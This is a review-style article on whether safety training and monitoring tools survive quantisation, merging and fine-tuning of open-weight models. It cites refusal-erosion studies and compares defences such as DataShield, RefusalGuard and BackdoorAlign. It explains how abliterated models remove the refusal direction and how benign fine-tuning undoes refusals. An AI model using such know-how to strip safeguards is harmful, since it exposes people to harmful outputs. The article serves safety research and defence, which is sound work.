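# Do AI safety methods tested on research models work on ordinary deployed models?

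## How do the models people run differ from the models used in safety research?

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that the developer sets during training. The developer first trains the model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Further training on examples and ratings teaches it to follow instructions and decline dangerous requests. AI safety research supplies methods for this later training and for checking its results, including ways to monitor a model while it runs, read its internal states, change its behaviour without retraining it, and search it for hidden faults.

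Researchers mostly test these methods on large models from leading laboratories or on small models that they built for the experiment. In both cases, somebody chose the data carefully and knows how the training went. Many people instead run modified copies of "open-weight" models, which are models whose developers have published the weights. Anyone can download these models, change them and share the result. For example, a firm may train one further on old support tickets, and a hobbyist may compress one to fit on a laptop. The original model is the version that the developer trained, evaluated and released, and a modified copy is any version that somebody makes from it.

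*International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a review with advisers from 30 countries, found important gaps in what is known about how well safeguards work in the real world, and called risk mitigation for open-weight models "immature". This is partly because an open-weight model often passes through many stages of modification and redistribution, and its developer can neither monitor the copies nor recall them (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*). Users can also easily switch off any filter the developer placed around the model, which leaves only the safeguards that remain in the weights themselves.

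### From release to deployment

Fine-tuning means continuing the training on new examples. In full fine-tuning every weight can change, and the computer needs memory for several times the model's own size. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is much cheaper. It freezes each large table of weights *W* and trains two thin tables, *B* and *A*, whose product it adds:

*W′ = W + BA*

If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 16, *B* and *A* together hold 131,072, less than one per cent of that. This reduction lets people with a single graphics card adapt a model with several billion parameters (here, weights), but it does not guarantee a small change in behaviour.

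Many kinds of people fine-tune models. For each original model it studied, *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) gathered twelve public fine-tunes from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. The lists for two of Meta's Llama models include university projects, an Italian adaptation, a finance model and a model that evaluates offers on the television programme *Shark Tank*. Both lists also include an "abliterated" model, whose maker deliberately removed its tendency to refuse requests.

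Quantisation stores a model's weights in fewer bits. Developers usually release weights at 16 bits each, so a model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes, compared with 4 to 5 gigabytes at 4 bits. Four bits can represent only sixteen whole numbers, say from −8 to 7, so the converter splits the weights into small blocks and gives each block a scale. Suppose the largest weight in a block is 0.35. Dividing by 7 gives a scale of 0.05. A weight of 0.137 becomes 0.137 / 0.05 = 2.74, which the converter rounds to 3. When the model runs, the software multiplies 3 by 0.05 and uses 0.15 instead of 0.137. A weight of 0.02 rounds to zero. If the block also held an outlier of 1.4, the scale would rise to 0.2, and the software would use 0.2 in place of 0.137. Real formats are more elaborate, but the error arises in the same way.

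People nearly always quantise models to fit them on the hardware they have. *Twice as Fast, Until It Isn't* (2026) notes that open models of 9 to 20 billion parameters need a data-centre card at 16 bits but fit on one consumer card after quantisation. Some developers publish quantised versions of their own models, and companies such as Red Hat publish them too. According to *Broken on Arrival* (Patodiya, 2026), registry operators or community volunteers typically convert the files that people run on their own computers. Quantised copies can outnumber fine-tunes. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), which traced family trees among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, gives the example of an IBM Granite model whose eighteen direct descendants were five fine-tunes and thirteen quantisations.

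Pruning removes weights, or whole layers, that seem to contribute little. It usually takes some retraining to repair the damage, so it is mostly the work of companies and research groups. Merging needs no training at all. In its simplest form it starts from the original weights *θ₀* and adds a share of the changes that each fine-tune made:

*θ = θ₀ + λ₁(θ₁ − θ₀) + λ₂(θ₂ − θ₀)*

Merging is popular with hobbyists because an ordinary computer can do the arithmetic. Its one firm requirement, stated in *Model Merging* (2026), is that all the models must be fine-tuned versions of the same original. Someone who merges popular fine-tunes without checking their history may well include an abliterated one.

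Distillation trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". Large developers do most of it, since they own the teachers. The student is a separate network with its own weights, so it learns the teacher's cautious behavior only if the training examples show it. People also combine these steps, so a single downloaded file may be a 4-bit version of a merge of several LoRA fine-tunes, each by a different person.

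### How many people run such models

Nobody has a full count of the models people run. Researchers can count only the servers that answer strangers on the public internet, most of which were left open by mistake or carelessness. For *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025), Hou, Han and colleagues queried FOFA, a search index of internet-connected machines, on 20 April 2025 and found 320,102 self-hosted services across fifteen tools. Of these, 155,423 ran Ollama, a program that downloads language models and runs them on the user's own machine. The larger total needs some care because it includes 24,531 instances of Jupyter Notebook, a general programming tool, and 6,206 services that shared one web domain and just two addresses.

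A direct scan gives a much lower number. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ollama in the Wild*, probed the whole IPv4 address space (the older and more common kind of internet address) every day from February 2025 to February 2026. They saw 152,137 distinct addresses running Ollama over the year, which is close to the earlier count, but only about 13,000 were live on a typical day. The daily count peaked at 16,821, five days after Hou and colleagues took their snapshot, which is about nine times as large. A search index can keep addresses that are no longer live, but that cannot fully explain the gap, because 309 of the 384 Ollama services that Hou and colleagues sampled answered requests without a login. The daily scan is probably the better guide to how many open servers exist at one time.

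Long-run totals are also misleading because addresses come and go. Half of those in the daily scan appeared on five days or fewer. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a study by a security company's research team with the scanning firm Censys, recorded 175,108 Ollama hosts over 293 days, but a core of about 23,000 produced most of the activity. The newest count is smaller still, with the security company Rapid7 finding 7,675 open Ollama servers on 10 November 2026, according to *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (Cornelißen, 2026). Differences in scanning method may explain some of the drop. Censys counted 267,915 servers in July 2026, up 63 per cent in nine months, but this figure covers AI-related software of every kind. Of those servers, 113,926 ran n8n, a workflow tool, according to *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers Run A Release With A Critical Flaw* (Hinton, 2026).

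These scans miss standard Ollama installations, such as those on a student's laptop or a clinic's internal server, because they accept connections only from the machine they run on. The total number of installations is therefore larger than the number exposed, possibly many times larger, but the factor is unknown. *Spanner* (2026) records 3,265,679 models on Hugging Face on 23 November 2026, with 441,895 tagged for text generation. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads from the site up to August 2025. Download counts don't show how many people use the models either, since automated systems fetch the same file repeatedly.

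The scans are more useful for showing what people run. SentinelLABS found one 4-bit format, Q4_K_M, on 48 per cent of hosts, and 4-bit formats made up 72 per cent of all the quantisations it saw. The most common size band was 8 to 14 billion parameters, found on 26 per cent of hosts. In their daily scan, Xu and colleagues most often found smollm2:135m, which has only 135 million parameters. The second most common was deepseek-r1:1.5b, which the Chinese company DeepSeek distilled from its far larger R1 model. Old releases such as Llama 3 and Mistral appeared almost every day of the year.

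These lists don't reliably show what owners chose, because an open Ollama server lets strangers load models onto it. Rapid7 found signs of outside access on 4,209 of the 7,675 servers it studied. *Economies of Open Intelligence* reports that average model size on Hugging Face rose seventeen-fold, while quantisation rose five-fold and disclosure of training data declined. The typical deployed model is therefore better described as compressed and poorly documented than as tiny.

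### Quantised files that do not work

In August 2026 Patodiya tested whether quantised copies of models function at all, a question that comes before whether they are safe. The test covered all 305 eligible files in fifteen model lines of the official Ollama library. Eligible files followed instructions, could write code and took up at most 8 gigabytes. Of these, 291 were quantised and 14 were plain 16-bit versions. Each file first attempted fifteen easy Python tasks. Files that solved at most two, while high-precision versions of the same model did well, went on to a benchmark of 164 tasks. Patodiya counted a file as non-functional if it solved fewer than a tenth of those.

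Seven files failed. Six solved none of the 164 tasks, and one solved six. All seven were models with at most 4 billion parameters, stored at roughly 2 or 3 bits per weight. The sample had 48 such files, so close to 15 per cent of them failed, compared with 2.3 per cent of all files. The failed files did not crash and still produced text at normal speed. One answer had a fluent opening, a function name and a description of the function, but no code.

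The files were converted correctly but still did not work. Patodiya downloaded the original weights of five of the seven and quantised them again with the recipe that the files' metadata indicated. All five rebuilds matched the library files exactly.

What the recipe lacked was calibration. A plain conversion chooses each block's scale without knowing which weights matter when the model runs. An importance matrix supplies that knowledge. The converter passes sample text through the model, records how strongly each weight's input is active, and then favours accuracy where the activity is high. In simplified form, it picks the scale *s* and the whole numbers *qᵢ* that make this sum small, where *aᵢ* is the recorded activity:

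*Σ aᵢ (wᵢ − s·qᵢ)²*

Patodiya rebuilt the files with such a matrix and kept the weights and software the same. The table gives the number of tasks solved out of 164. The digit in each level name is the approximate number of bits.

| Model | Level | Library file | With calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | q2_K | 0 | 106–113 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | q3_K_S | 0 | 13–30 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | q3_K_M | 0 | 76–89 |
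| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | q3_K_L | 0 | 80–86 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | q2_K | 0 | 34–37 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | q2_K | 0 | no rebuild |
| Llama 3.2 1B | q3_K_S | 6 | no rebuild |

Calibration restored more than half of the Qwen model's lost function at three of the four failing levels. At those three levels, the model completed 46 to 69 per cent of tasks, compared with 80 per cent for the library's 4-bit file. The Phi result is harder to attribute to calibration, because the higher of its two figures comes from a build that also used a newer mix of number formats, and that mix alone raised the score from 0 to 21.

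The smaller Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B still worked under the same uncalibrated recipe, solving 13 to 15 of the 15 easy tasks, so neither bit width nor parameter count predicts the failure. In an earlier version of the study, Patodiya wrongly blamed a defective conversion because the comparison files came from another distributor, who had also calibrated them, and either difference could have explained the failure.

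The audit tested only Python programming, and its count of seven is a lower bound because the criterion misses model lines that score badly even at 16 bits. The audit didn't test safety, but a model that produces only word fragments won't carry out any harmful requests, so a crude safety test would give it a perfect score.

### Five meanings of poor quality

People who call a deployed model "mediocre" may mean any of five things. It may have few parameters, which limits what it could learn. Its weights may be stored at low precision, which adds a rounding error to each one. Somebody may have fine-tuned it on poor data, such as mislabelled examples, duplicates, or scraped conversations of unknown origin. The training recipe may have been careless even with good data, for instance with a learning rate so high that new training overwrote what the model had already learned. Or the documentation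 may be missing, so nobody downstream can tell which of the other faults the model has.

A model's size is separate from how carefully it was trained and documented. A small model can come from an excellent team that publishes everything, and a large one can be the product of a few hours of careless fine-tuning. Rounding changes all the weights slightly, regardless of what they represent, whereas fine-tuning moves them in whatever direction the training examples favour. A monitoring tool's surviving 4-bit rounding is therefore no reason to expect it to survive training on mislabelled data. Similarly, a method that fails on a model with 1 billion parameters may work well on a badly documented one with 14 billion. The effects also can't simply be added together. For example, the smaller of the two Qwen models was harmed less by the same loss of precision.

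Unlike the other differences, missing documentation leaves the weights unchanged, but it can still break a model in use. Chat models expect a template, a fixed pattern of markers that separates the user's turns from the model's. Patodiya found two community files of a 6.7-billion-parameter coding model that came without one. They solved 16 and 18 of 164 tasks. With the correct template, the same weights solved 98 and 101. A safety researcher using those files could have mistaken the missing template for a defect in the model. Public fine-tunes also have documentation problems.

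### The instruments of safety research

Researchers most often measure refusal, when a model declines a request. Harmful compliance is the share of harmful requests that a model carries out. Another language model, called a judge, usually labels each answer as refusal or compliance, because there are too many answers to read by hand. A guard model is a separate classifier that screens a model's inputs or outputs.

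Other methods work on the model's internal state. At each layer, for each token, the network holds a list of several thousand numbers, the vector *h*. To find the refusal direction, a researcher runs a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, takes *h* at a chosen layer and token position, and subtracts one average from the other:

*r = mean of h over harmful requests − mean of h over harmless requests*

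In many chat models, deleting the part of *h* that lies along *r* stops the model from refusing, and adding *r* makes it refuse harmless questions. People make abliterated models by deleting that part of *h*.

A probe is a simple classifier that detects a property from the model's internal state *h*. It computes a weighted sum *w·h + b* and classifies the state as, for example, "harmful" when the sum exceeds a threshold. Steering changes the model's behaviour by altering *h* while the model runs, typically by replacing it with *h + αv*, where *v* is a chosen direction and *α* sets the strength. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites *h* as a combination of a few active features from a dictionary of many thousands. Researchers then try to give each feature a meaning, such as "Arabic text" or "request for a password".

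Researchers also build model organisms to test whether such instruments can expose hidden faults. These are models they train to have a known unwanted behaviour, so that they can check an auditor's findings against it.

### Inherited behaviour, reused tools and repeated procedures

The question of whether a safety method "works" on an ordinary model covers three different situations, and a result in one shows little about the others.

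Inherited behaviour is safe conduct that the developer trained into the original model and that a copy is expected to keep. For example, a shop might fine-tune a Llama model on its product catalogue without doing any safety work, assuming that the model will still refuse harmful requests. That assumption can fail even when the new data are harmless. Casper and colleagues list benign fine-tuning among the modifications that have drawn harmful behaviour from models that were relatively safe on release. Quantisation also puts this assumption at risk, though by a different mechanism.

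A reused tool is one fitted on the original model and applied unchanged to a copy. For example, a company might fit a probe for harmful requests on the 16-bit original, then serve customers a 4-bit version with the same probe attached. The probe's parameters *w* and *b* are unchanged, but the copy's internal states have shifted, so the probe may misread the copy even if the copy refuses exactly as the original did. The probe may also still recognise harmful requests that the copy, unlike the original, carries out.

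A team that repeats a procedure on its own model doesn't need any results from the research model. For example, a team with a 1.5-billion-parameter model can run harmful and harmless requests through it and compute a new refusal direction from the difference between the average activations for each set. This works only if the weaker model has the structure that the method relies on. If the model refuses erratically, the two averages may hardly differ, and the direction between them will be mostly noise.

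If a paper fits a new probe on each quantised copy of a model and reports high accuracy throughout, its results show that the fitting procedure works on those copies. They are easy to misread as evidence that a company can keep using its old probe after quantising its model, which the paper didn't test.

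## Does safety training survive ordinary fine-tuning, and can it be protected?

In 2023 Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning can easily remove the refusals that a copy inherits from the original model. According to *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (Hsiung, Pang and colleagues, 2025), which recounts the finding, about 100 harmful examples were enough to undo a model's safety training. Even fine-tuning on Alpaca, a commonly used public set of some 52,000 everyday instructions and answers, weakened it.

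Later models show the same effect. In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to fine-tune Llama 3.1 8B on 10,000 Alpaca examples, then tested it on DirectHarm4, a benchmark of plainly harmful requests. Harmful compliance rose from 11 to 62 per cent. With 10,000 examples from Dolly, another public instruction set, it reached 80.5 per cent. Narrower data seem to do less damage, but still a lot. In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026) trained the same model on school mathematics problems and on medical exam questions, and found harmful compliance of 34 and 33 per cent respectively on the same benchmark.

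Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) report the highest figure in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. Fine-tuning on only 100 benign examples raised harmful compliance from almost nothing to as much as 85.7 per cent, while accuracy on a science quiz fell by only about 10 per cent. However, they did the safety training themselves, and models released by developers may be more robust. At the other end of the range, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety Offset Learning* that ordinary benign data did comparatively modest harm to the safety of three released models.

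The amount of training also matters. When Zhang and colleagues used 1,000 randomly chosen Alpaca examples instead of 10,000, harmful compliance was 26 per cent on DirectHarm4. On another benchmark, HEx-PHI, it fell from 7.9 to 5.2 per cent. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) followed Qwen3 8B through its training on 5,000 Dolly examples. They measured how far this benign training moved the weights in a "danger direction", the change that training on harmful answers produces. A separate model rated the safety of the answers. Its score fell only from about 5 to 4 while the weights were drifting fastest, then dropped below 1 after the drift had slowed. A model that still refuses harmful requests after a short training run could therefore stop refusing them during the full run.

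### Why refusal gives way

One explanation is that refusal depends on the first few words of an answer. Once a model has written "I can't help with that", the rest of the refusal follows almost automatically, so safety training may have changed little beyond those opening words. Fine-tuning on data in which every answer starts helpfully would then overwrite that change. Qi and colleagues later named this reliance on the opening words "shallow" safety alignment.

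Some evidence supports the view that safety depends on the opening tokens of an answer. Guo and colleagues started their fine-tuned models' answers with a fixed refusal-style opening, without changing any weights, and harmful compliance fell by 50 per cent. But the opening tokens can't be the full explanation, because protecting them isn't enough. Qi and colleagues proposed Constrained SFT, a training method that penalises large changes to the first tokens. According to *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, an attack that uses purely benign data still produces high harmful compliance under this method.

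Hsiung and colleagues expected refusal to break more easily when the examples that taught the model to refuse resemble the later fine-tuning data. Because developers rarely publish their safety data, the team did the safety training themselves. They taught the base Llama 2 7B model to follow instructions and mixed in examples of harmful requests with refusals. For different versions of the model, they chose these examples to be the most similar to the later fine-tuning data, the least similar, or a random selection. They counted two examples as similar if the model's internal states at the end of each pointed in nearly the same direction. They then fine-tuned each version on Alpaca.

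With 5,000 safety examples, harmful compliance rose from about 7 per cent to 44.7 per cent for the similar set, 41.3 for the random one and 39.7 for the dissimilar one. Similarity accounts for 5 points of a rise of more than 30. With 1,000 safety examples, the random set, rather than the similar one, did worst, at 56.3 per cent, against 48.3 for the similar set and 45.3 for the dissimilar one. The amount of safety data made a larger difference, as harmful compliance reached only 32.3 per cent with the full set of about 7,700 examples. Similarity may well play some part, but someone who adapts a released model can't see the developer's safety data, let alone change it.

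The best-supported explanation is that fine-tuning makes the model more compliant in general but leaves intact its ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Zhang and colleagues measured two directions in the internal states of Llama 3 8B, one separating harmful from harmless requests and the other separating compliant answers from refusals. The two directions are almost at right angles in the middle layers, so a model can move far along the compliance direction with little movement along the harmfulness direction. After benign fine-tuning, the harmfulness reading for DirectHarm4 requests barely changed, the compliance reading rose much more, and harmful and harmless requests still formed separate clusters.

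Guo and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They decoded the model's internal state at every layer to see which words it favoured as the start of the answer. In the fine-tuned model, refusal words still gained strength through the later layers, as they had before fine-tuning, but compliant words gained strength earlier and ended up stronger. When the researchers copied internal states between the safe and fine-tuned versions, the final layer had the most influence on which kind of word ended up stronger.

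Asif and Mohammadi Amiri found that during standard fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 8B, the part of the internal state along the refusal directions shrank by about a third, while harmful compliance rose from 7 to 41 per cent. Fine-tuning therefore weakens the refusal signal itself, rather than merely strengthening signals that compete with it. The fine-tuned model still seems to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. After training on mathematics problems, it complied with 36 per cent of the requests in another benchmark, AdvBench, yet its answers scored 0.93 for showing awareness that a request was harmful, on a scale where 1 is the best score any model reached.

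This account also fits the training data. Alpaca and Dolly consist almost entirely of requests followed by helpful answers, so a model fine-tuned on thousands of these examples gets almost no practice in declining requests.

### Which training data do most damage

Earlier researchers suspected that a small number of unusual examples cause the damage fine-tuning does to safety training. Each example pushes the model's weights in some direction, called its gradient, and a few might push directly against the safety training. Guo and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning on the examples that conflicted most with safety training, on those that conflicted least, and on a random selection. All three sets did comparable damage.

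Yet examples differ greatly when ranked another way. Wang, Zhang and colleagues simulated one training step on each example and computed whether it moved the weights more towards the danger direction or towards a matching safety direction. They ranked the Dolly examples by this score, took five sets of 1,000 from the top of the ranking to the bottom, and fine-tuned a separate copy of each model on each set. The table shows the percentage of harmful compliance afterwards on the CategoricalHarmfulQA benchmark.

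| Model | Riskiest set | Second | Third | Fourth | Safest set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80 | 57 | 37 | 5 | 5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 71 | 29 | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 45 | 15 | 5 | 3 | 0 |

They also re-tested an older ranking by gradient conflict, which put the five sets in the right order in only one of six trials. Guo and colleagues' result therefore probably shows that conflict is a poor measure of risk, but it doesn't show that all benign examples are equally dangerous.

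Some kinds of training example damage safety more than others. Zhang and colleagues found that open-ended questions were more likely to make a model stop refusing, and that the examples that did this tended to have longer answers. Hsiung and colleagues grouped Alpaca by question format and drew 100 examples from a group that asked for lists. These damaged Llama 2 7B's safety more than the same number of examples that an earlier method had picked for their resemblance to harmful data. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang and colleagues showed that harmless questions do particular damage if the original model tends to refuse them and the training data supply a helpful answer. A pharmacy's file of questions about overdoses might contain many such examples, although nobody chose them with bad intentions.

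An amateur who screens fine-tuning data with a guard model can end up with a less safe model than one trained on randomly chosen data. Zhang and colleagues ranked Dolly with Llama Guard 3 and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the 1,000 examples it rated safest. Harmful compliance on DirectHarm4 reached 55 per cent, compared with 21.5 per cent for random examples and 41 per cent for the examples rated most unsafe. On Alpaca, the same screening helped a little, with harmful compliance at 19 per cent, compared with 26 per cent for random examples. Guard models are built to detect harmful content, and both datasets contain hardly any.

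### Fine-tuning in nine languages

Nearly all these experiments used English. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) tested other languages in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, which evaluated 357 models. They generated 1,000 question-and-answer pairs in English, checked by hand that none touched on safety, and translated them into Chinese, Danish, Greek, Hindi, Irish, Portuguese, Spanish and Tagalog. They then fine-tuned six small models (0.6 to 4 billion parameters) from the Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 families on each language, using three random seeds and two lengths of training. The 357 models also included the originals and a set of runs with altered settings. Each model responded to the same 440 harmful requests in English and in the language of its fine-tuning.

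Similar data had very different effects across models and training languages. On English requests, harmful compliance in Gemma 3 1B rose from 30 per cent to 65.5 per cent after training in English, 72 per cent after Portuguese and 77 per cent after Hindi. In Llama 3.2 1B, it rose from 34.5 per cent to 38, 49.5 and 50.5 per cent respectively. Gemma 3 4B looked safe when trained and tested in English, because its compliance hardly changed. After training in Portuguese, however, it carried out four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as the original model had. The larger models generally changed less than the smaller ones.

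Changes in safety were largely independent of changes in capability. Hawkins and colleagues gave every model a shortened version of MMLU, a general-knowledge test. Llama 3.2 1B became more compliant with harmful requests as its score fell. In both Qwen models and Gemma 3 4B, compliance generally fell while the score rose or stayed level. Compliance and score rose together in Gemma 3 1B and, less strongly, in Llama 3.2 3B. A developer who checks only that a fine-tuned model still answers questions well therefore learns little about whether it still refuses harmful requests.

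A fall in compliance doesn't always mean that a model has become safer. Qwen3 0.6B's compliance fell from 83 per cent to as low as 36.5 per cent after training in Hindi, but the model also began to fail at harmless requests, so it had probably become less capable overall. Poor translation may explain some of the Irish results. Native speakers judged 17 per cent of a sample of the Irish translations inaccurate, compared with at most 2 per cent in any other language, and Gemma 3 1B's compliance rose sharply after training in every language except Irish. Among the other languages, translation quality showed no clear relation to safety.

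The study is also evidence that refusal does not weaken in proportion to how far a model moves from the original. In five of the six models, training in English changed the internal safety direction most, yet the copies trained in English often stayed closest to the original's rate of compliance. The direction of the change is probably what matters, as the work on danger directions also suggests.

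### Filtering the training data

If some examples cause most of the damage, removing them before training should reduce it. Zhang and colleagues' filter, DataShield, selects examples to remove by estimating how strongly each would push the model towards compliance.

It starts with 100 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer and a refusal. The user runs both through the original model and averages the internal state *h* over all the tokens of each answer. The difference between the two averages gives the compliance direction:

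*v = mean of h over harmful answers − mean of h over refusals*

The filter computes *v* at every layer and keeps the layer where the harmful answers and refusals separate most cleanly, which was layer 14 in both Llama models and layer 19 in Qwen2.5 7B. It then scales *v* to length 1. For each training example, let *y′* be the answer in the dataset and *y* the answer that the original model would have given. The score is

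*score = (h(y′) − h(y)) · v*

Suppose for simplicity that *h* has only two numbers and *v* is (0.6, 0.8). The model's own answer to a question has the state (1.0, 0.5), so its position along *v* is 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.0. The dataset's answer has the state (2.0, 1.5), which gives 2.4. The example scores 2.4 − 1.0 = 1.4, and training on it would move the model well towards compliance. If another example's dataset answer is at 1.1 and the model's own answer is again at 1.0, that example scores 0.1 and is nearly harmless. The filter discards the fifth of the examples with the highest scores.

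Generating the model's own answer to every question is slow, so the filter instead uses the internal state at the last token of the question. Zhang and colleagues checked this shortcut on seven datasets and found that average scores had a correlation above 0.9 with GPT-4's judgments of how compliant the answers were. Because that check compares whole datasets, it is weaker evidence of how well the shortcut ranks individual examples within a dataset.

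They also ran four competing filters on the same 10,000 examples. GradSafe and Bi-Anchoring compare an example's gradient with the gradients of known harmful data, SEAL trains a separate ranking model, and LARF compares internal states at layers that are sensitive to refusal. Each filter removed a fifth of the data. The table shows Llama 3.1 8B's rate of harmful compliance on DirectHarm4, in per cent.

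| Training data | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| Unfiltered | 61.8 | 80.5 |
| GradSafe | 58.3 | 78.8 |
| Bi-Anchoring | 52.0 | 71.5 |
| SEAL | 42.5 | 53.8 |
| LARF | 39.5 | 50.3 |
| DataShield | 32.5 | 47.0 |

DataShield roughly halves the damage, but the fine-tuned model still carries out three to four times as many harmful requests as the original. A much stricter selection works better: training on only the 1,000 lowest-scoring examples left harmful compliance at 0.8 per cent for Alpaca and 3.3 per cent for Dolly, lower than before fine-tuning. But a firm with a few hundred support tickets would have too little data left if it discarded most of them.

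### Constraining the update

Other methods keep all the data but limit what the model can learn from it. LoRA does this to some extent, because it can add only a simple change to each table of weights. Guo and colleagues found that the collapse of refusal was delayed by both LoRA and ASAM, a training method that favours solutions where small changes in the weights have less effect. Both helped less as the amount of data grew.

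Asif and Mohammadi Amiri's RefusalGuard targets refusal specifically. It freezes the original weights and trains small modules that edit the internal state, changing *h* to *h̃*. Beforehand, the user extracts a handful of refusal directions from the original model. During training, the method adds a penalty to the usual measure of error on the task:

*total loss = task loss + λ · average of ‖P(h̃ − h)‖²*

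Here *P* keeps only the part of the edit that lies along the refusal directions. The modules incur a penalty for any movement along those directions, with its strength set by *λ*, but can change everything else freely. With *λ* at zero, harmful compliance in Llama 3.1 8B was 41 per cent. At 0.1, it fell to 12 per cent, while the task score fell from 0.781 to 0.772. At 0.5, harmful compliance was 7 per cent, the same as before training, and the task score was 0.749.

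The method also did well on ordinary tasks. After training on the medical questions, the model complied with 4 to 5 per cent of harmful requests across three benchmarks, compared with 33 to 38 per cent for plain LoRA, and accuracy on the questions fell from 79.2 to 77.5 per cent. However, Asif and Mohammadi Amiri compared their method only with plain LoRA in these benign tests. They compared it with other defences only after training on ten harmful examples, which is a different problem.

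### Mixing in safety examples

The simplest protection is to add some harmful requests with refusals to the fine-tuning data. Hsiung and colleagues tested this with the version of Llama 2 7B that had received all their safety data. Adding safety examples equal to 3 per cent of Alpaca, a broad set of instructions, cut harmful compliance from 32.3 to 21.7 per cent. With SAMSum, a set of chat conversations and their summaries, the same proportion cut it from 29.7 to 2.7 per cent. Safety examples may work better alongside a narrow task such as summarising chats than alongside broad instructions, but two datasets are too few to establish this.

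A variant called BackdoorAlign puts a secret string of text in front of each added safety example, and the operator later puts the same string in front of users' requests. In the Alpaca experiment, this reduced harmful compliance to 3.7 per cent, but the model's usefulness score fell from 5.96 to 5.26. *Safety at One Shot* (2026), which proposes a competing method, also lists lower performance on general tasks as a drawback of the hidden string. The protection suits a company that controls its own server, because anyone who downloads the model and runs it without the string would lose much of the benefit.

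Lisa, another widely cited method, also trains on safety data during fine-tuning. *Safety at One Shot* objects that Lisa needs a lot of this data, which raises the cost for a small team.

### Do the protections hold in other settings?

Researchers usually test a defence on datasets of their own choosing. Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla (2025), in *SafeTuneBed*, surveyed 24 defences from the previous year and found that over 60 per cent were tested on a combination of datasets that no other defence had used. They built a common set of tools for comparing defences and tried it on Llama 2 7B with seven fine-tuning tasks. They ran each task with clean data, with 5 per cent harmful examples and with 30 per cent.

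After fine-tuning on clean data with plain LoRA, models complied with between 12 and 25 per cent of AdvBench's harmful requests, depending on the task. Vaccine, a method that developers apply during the original safety training, gave the same range. With Lisa, a defence designed for data that may contain harmful examples, compliance went as high as 39 per cent, so for an honest user with harmless data it could be worse than no defence. Lisa helped only when the data included harmful examples. On Alpaca with 30 per cent harmful examples, it held compliance to 18.6 per cent, while LoRA and Vaccine both reached 38.5. Hossain and colleagues counted any answer without a typical refusal phrase as harmful compliance, so some of these answers may have been harmless.

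The later comparisons come mostly from researchers promoting their own new methods, and their results don't fully agree. A filter that works on one model can also be useless on another of nearly the same size. LARF was the second-best filter in Zhang and colleagues' tests. When Wang and colleagues used it to rank examples from Dolly for *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, it separated risky examples from safe ones quite well on Qwen3 8B, where fine-tuning on the riskiest set led to 84 per cent harmful compliance and on the safest to 1 per cent. On Llama 2 7B, the riskiest and safest sets led to 1.3 and 1.6 per cent, and the middle set did the most damage.

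Their own risk scores transferred better between models. Scores computed with Llama 3.1 8B ranked the data correctly for Qwen3 8B, and scores from Qwen3 8B worked for the versions with 14 and 32 billion parameters. Transfer matters for ordinary users because computing the scores requires deliberately training a model on harmful answers. One research group could do that work and publish a ranking of the data in Alpaca or Dolly for everyone else, though this wouldn't help with a firm's private data.

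Training settings also vary between experiments, and few researchers use the ones a beginner would choose. LoRA software multiplies the added product *BA* by a scaling ratio, *α/r*, where *r* is the rank, so a higher ratio strengthens the effect of the same training. Hawkins and colleagues used a ratio of 8 for their main results, which they acknowledge is fairly strong, and repeated part of the study with a ratio of 2. That repeat is the closest this line of work comes to testing ordinary settings. In Gemma 3 1B, English training raised harmful compliance from 30 per cent to 65.5 at the higher ratio and to 44 at the lower one. Hindi training raised it to 77 and 45 respectively. In Llama 3.2 1B, English training at the lower ratio barely changed harmful compliance, from 34.5 to 35.0 per cent, but Portuguese and Hindi training still added about 8 points. Moderate settings therefore reduce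 the damage considerably but do not reliably prevent it.

Hawkins and colleagues tested no defences, and most tests of defences use larger models. DataShield's trials used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and SafeTuneBed's used one with 7 billion. The smallest model in RefusalGuard's trials was Gemma 2 2B, twice the size of the model whose refusals weakened most in the multilingual study.

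## How safe are publicly shared fine-tunes, and can they be repaired afterwards?

Researchers made nearly all the fine-tuned models described so far, so they knew the training data and had the exact original for comparison. Someone who downloads a fine-tune from Hugging Face often doesn't know the training data or have the exact original. Some public models are unsafe on purpose. A 2026 count found 3,471 that their makers had "uncensored". In the rest, any loss of safety is accidental, and the maker may not have noticed it.

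### An audit of fourteen public models

Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, audited public derivatives of two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 1.7B. Using a snapshot of Hugging Face from 7 January 2026, they ranked recent text models of 1 to 2 billion parameters by number of derivatives and chose four families. These had 2,688 fine-tunes and adapters (LoRA additions shared as separate files). A keyword filter kept the 1,298 whose descriptions mentioned training methods or safety. The researchers used a language model to check whether each description stated the task, training method, dataset and any safety measures. Only 362 named the dataset, and 147 mentioned safety.

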